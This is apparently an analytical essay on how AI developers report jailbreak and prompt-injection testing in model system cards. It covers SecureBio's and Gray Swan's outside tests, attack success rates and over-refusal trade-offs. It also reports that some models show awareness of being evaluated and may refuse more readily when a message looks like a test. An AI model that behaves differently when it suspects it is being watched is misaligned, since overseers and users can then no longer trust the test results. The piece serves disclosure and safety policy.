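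Even an adaptive test may overstate robustness if the model behaves differently under test. Help Net Security reports that remarks about possibly being in an evaluation appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of awareness of being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra. Neither finding is specifically about jailbreaks, but a model that refuses more readily when a message looks like a test would do better against red-teamers than against ordinary users. Developers could check for this by comparing refusal rates in conversations with and without such remarks.

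### The terms for outside testers

SecureBio gives an unusually clear account of its access to GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio received access |
| 30 October | It delivered preliminary findings |
| 6 November | It received updated versions close to the one planned for launch |
| 13 November | It delivered its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI released the model |
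| 2 December | SecureBio published a summary and its full technical report |

OpenAI supplied one variant without the biological classifiers, another with no biological safeguards in the model or around it, and others with full production safeguards. SecureBio found that an early variant without the classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while every variant with production safeguards refused them all. A tester with access only to the production system would have recorded a perfect score and missed that the model's own refusals, one of the two layers of protection, were hardly working.

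After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The fix was prompt and useful, but this was the same task that had exposed the failure, so the result provides little evidence about other requests or attackers who adapt. SecureBio's summary doesn't mention testing harmless requests close to the forbidden ones, which would show whether the updated variant now refuses too much.

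SecureBio had limited time for a wider search. It had at most 15 working days between receiving access and delivering its final report, compared with the 20 that the EU code sets for most evaluations, and only a week with the updated versions. However, its final report reached OpenAI four days before the release, and readers could see the results two weeks after the release.

A list of testers' names is much less informative than a description of the attacks they tried. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. The article mentions them in connection with the model's own unsafe behaviour, so their involvement is no evidence that Fable's classifiers withstand jailbreaks.

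Mowshowitz notes that the GPT-6.2 card includes conflicting outside assessments. Sequitur Research found large improvements in biological capability, while SecureBio found a mix of gains and declines. These results don't measure jailbreak resistance, but publishing both is a good sign, because readers would learn almost nothing from outside testing if a company published only favorable findings.

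The Astra card also gives more detail about an outside test of prompt injection than about OpenAI's own jailbreak tests. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from competitions in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts per scenario against a version of Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is static because the attacks predate Astra's release.

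### Claims about the next version

In September, OpenAI called Astra its most robust frontier model against jailbreaks. By November it had observed regressions in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and had adjusted what both models refuse in response to high-risk requests. Mowshowitz welcomes the plain admission and says the adjustment partly mitigated the problem. The regressions show why each new version needs a new search for attacks, even when the same company releases it ten weeks later.

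The adjustment may have fixed the weakness, or it may only have made both models refuse more requests of every kind. Measuring over-refusal on the adjusted versions would help show which. The Astra card reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. However, OpenAI ran its safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards such as classifiers, which can also block legitimate users.

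Anthropic makes the opposite kind of claim for Fable 5.2, which blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Help Net Security reports that the company considers the safeguards equally robust. If the old version blocked 1,000 requests, 700 of them false alarms and 300 correctly, the new version would block 450. Those could be 150 false alarms and the same 300 correct blocks, which would be a great improvement for legitimate users. Or both kinds could have fallen in proportion, to 315 and 135, and more than half the forbidden requests that the old version stopped would now get through. Total blocks fall by 55% in both cases, so Anthropic's claim depends entirely on how it tested robustness.

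For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" has the same meaning as in the company's draft severity scale, this covers only the highest of five levels, and Anthropic could have found any number of jailbreaks one level below. The executive summary doesn't include the number of hours spent searching, whereas press coverage of a similar claim about Fable 5 gave a figure of more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers still need to become more robust and will block some harmless requests in the meantime.

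### Reasons for saying less

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. The most serious is misuse, because attackers can reuse a published prompt that works, and even results by class can help them. Suppose a system resists five classes of attack and is weak against a sixth, and an attacker needs a day to try each. Without guidance, the attacker needs 3.5 days on average to find the weak class. If the system card named that class, the attacker would save 2.5 days. When the weakness gives users help with weapons, this is a reason to delay the result until the developer has fixed the weakness, or to give it only to a regulator.

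Developers can name the classes of attack they tried with little risk of helping attackers, because public taxonomies already list them. Reporting the hours spent, the safeguards switched on and the judge's error rate would help attackers even less.

An outside organisation has a strong reason to hide its test prompts from developers, who could train their models on them. That reason is weaker for a developer's own system card, because the developer already has the prompts and could train on them whether or not it publishes them. Other companies might train on published prompts, but they would gain little from a summary such as "role-play: 200 attempts". Keeping an attacker out of training, as OpenAI did, addresses the problem more directly than keeping the prompts secret.

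Commercial secrecy can justify leaving out how a classifier works or how a company generates its training data. It is a weaker reason for leaving out how much effort went into the attacks. OpenAI has already disclosed the computing time it spent searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has disclosed the number of attack attempts for Opus 4.5. Neither figure would help a competitor build a better model. Publishing a high over-refusal rate might put customers off, but they need that information more than anyone else does.

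The list of attack classes a developer did not try is the hardest item to justify publishing, because it could direct attackers to those classes. But a company needs the list to decide whether to rely on the system, and keeping it secret leaves any weaknesses in place for attackers to find on their own. If a developer doesn't want to disclose that it skipped a class, such as gradual escalation, it can test that class before release.
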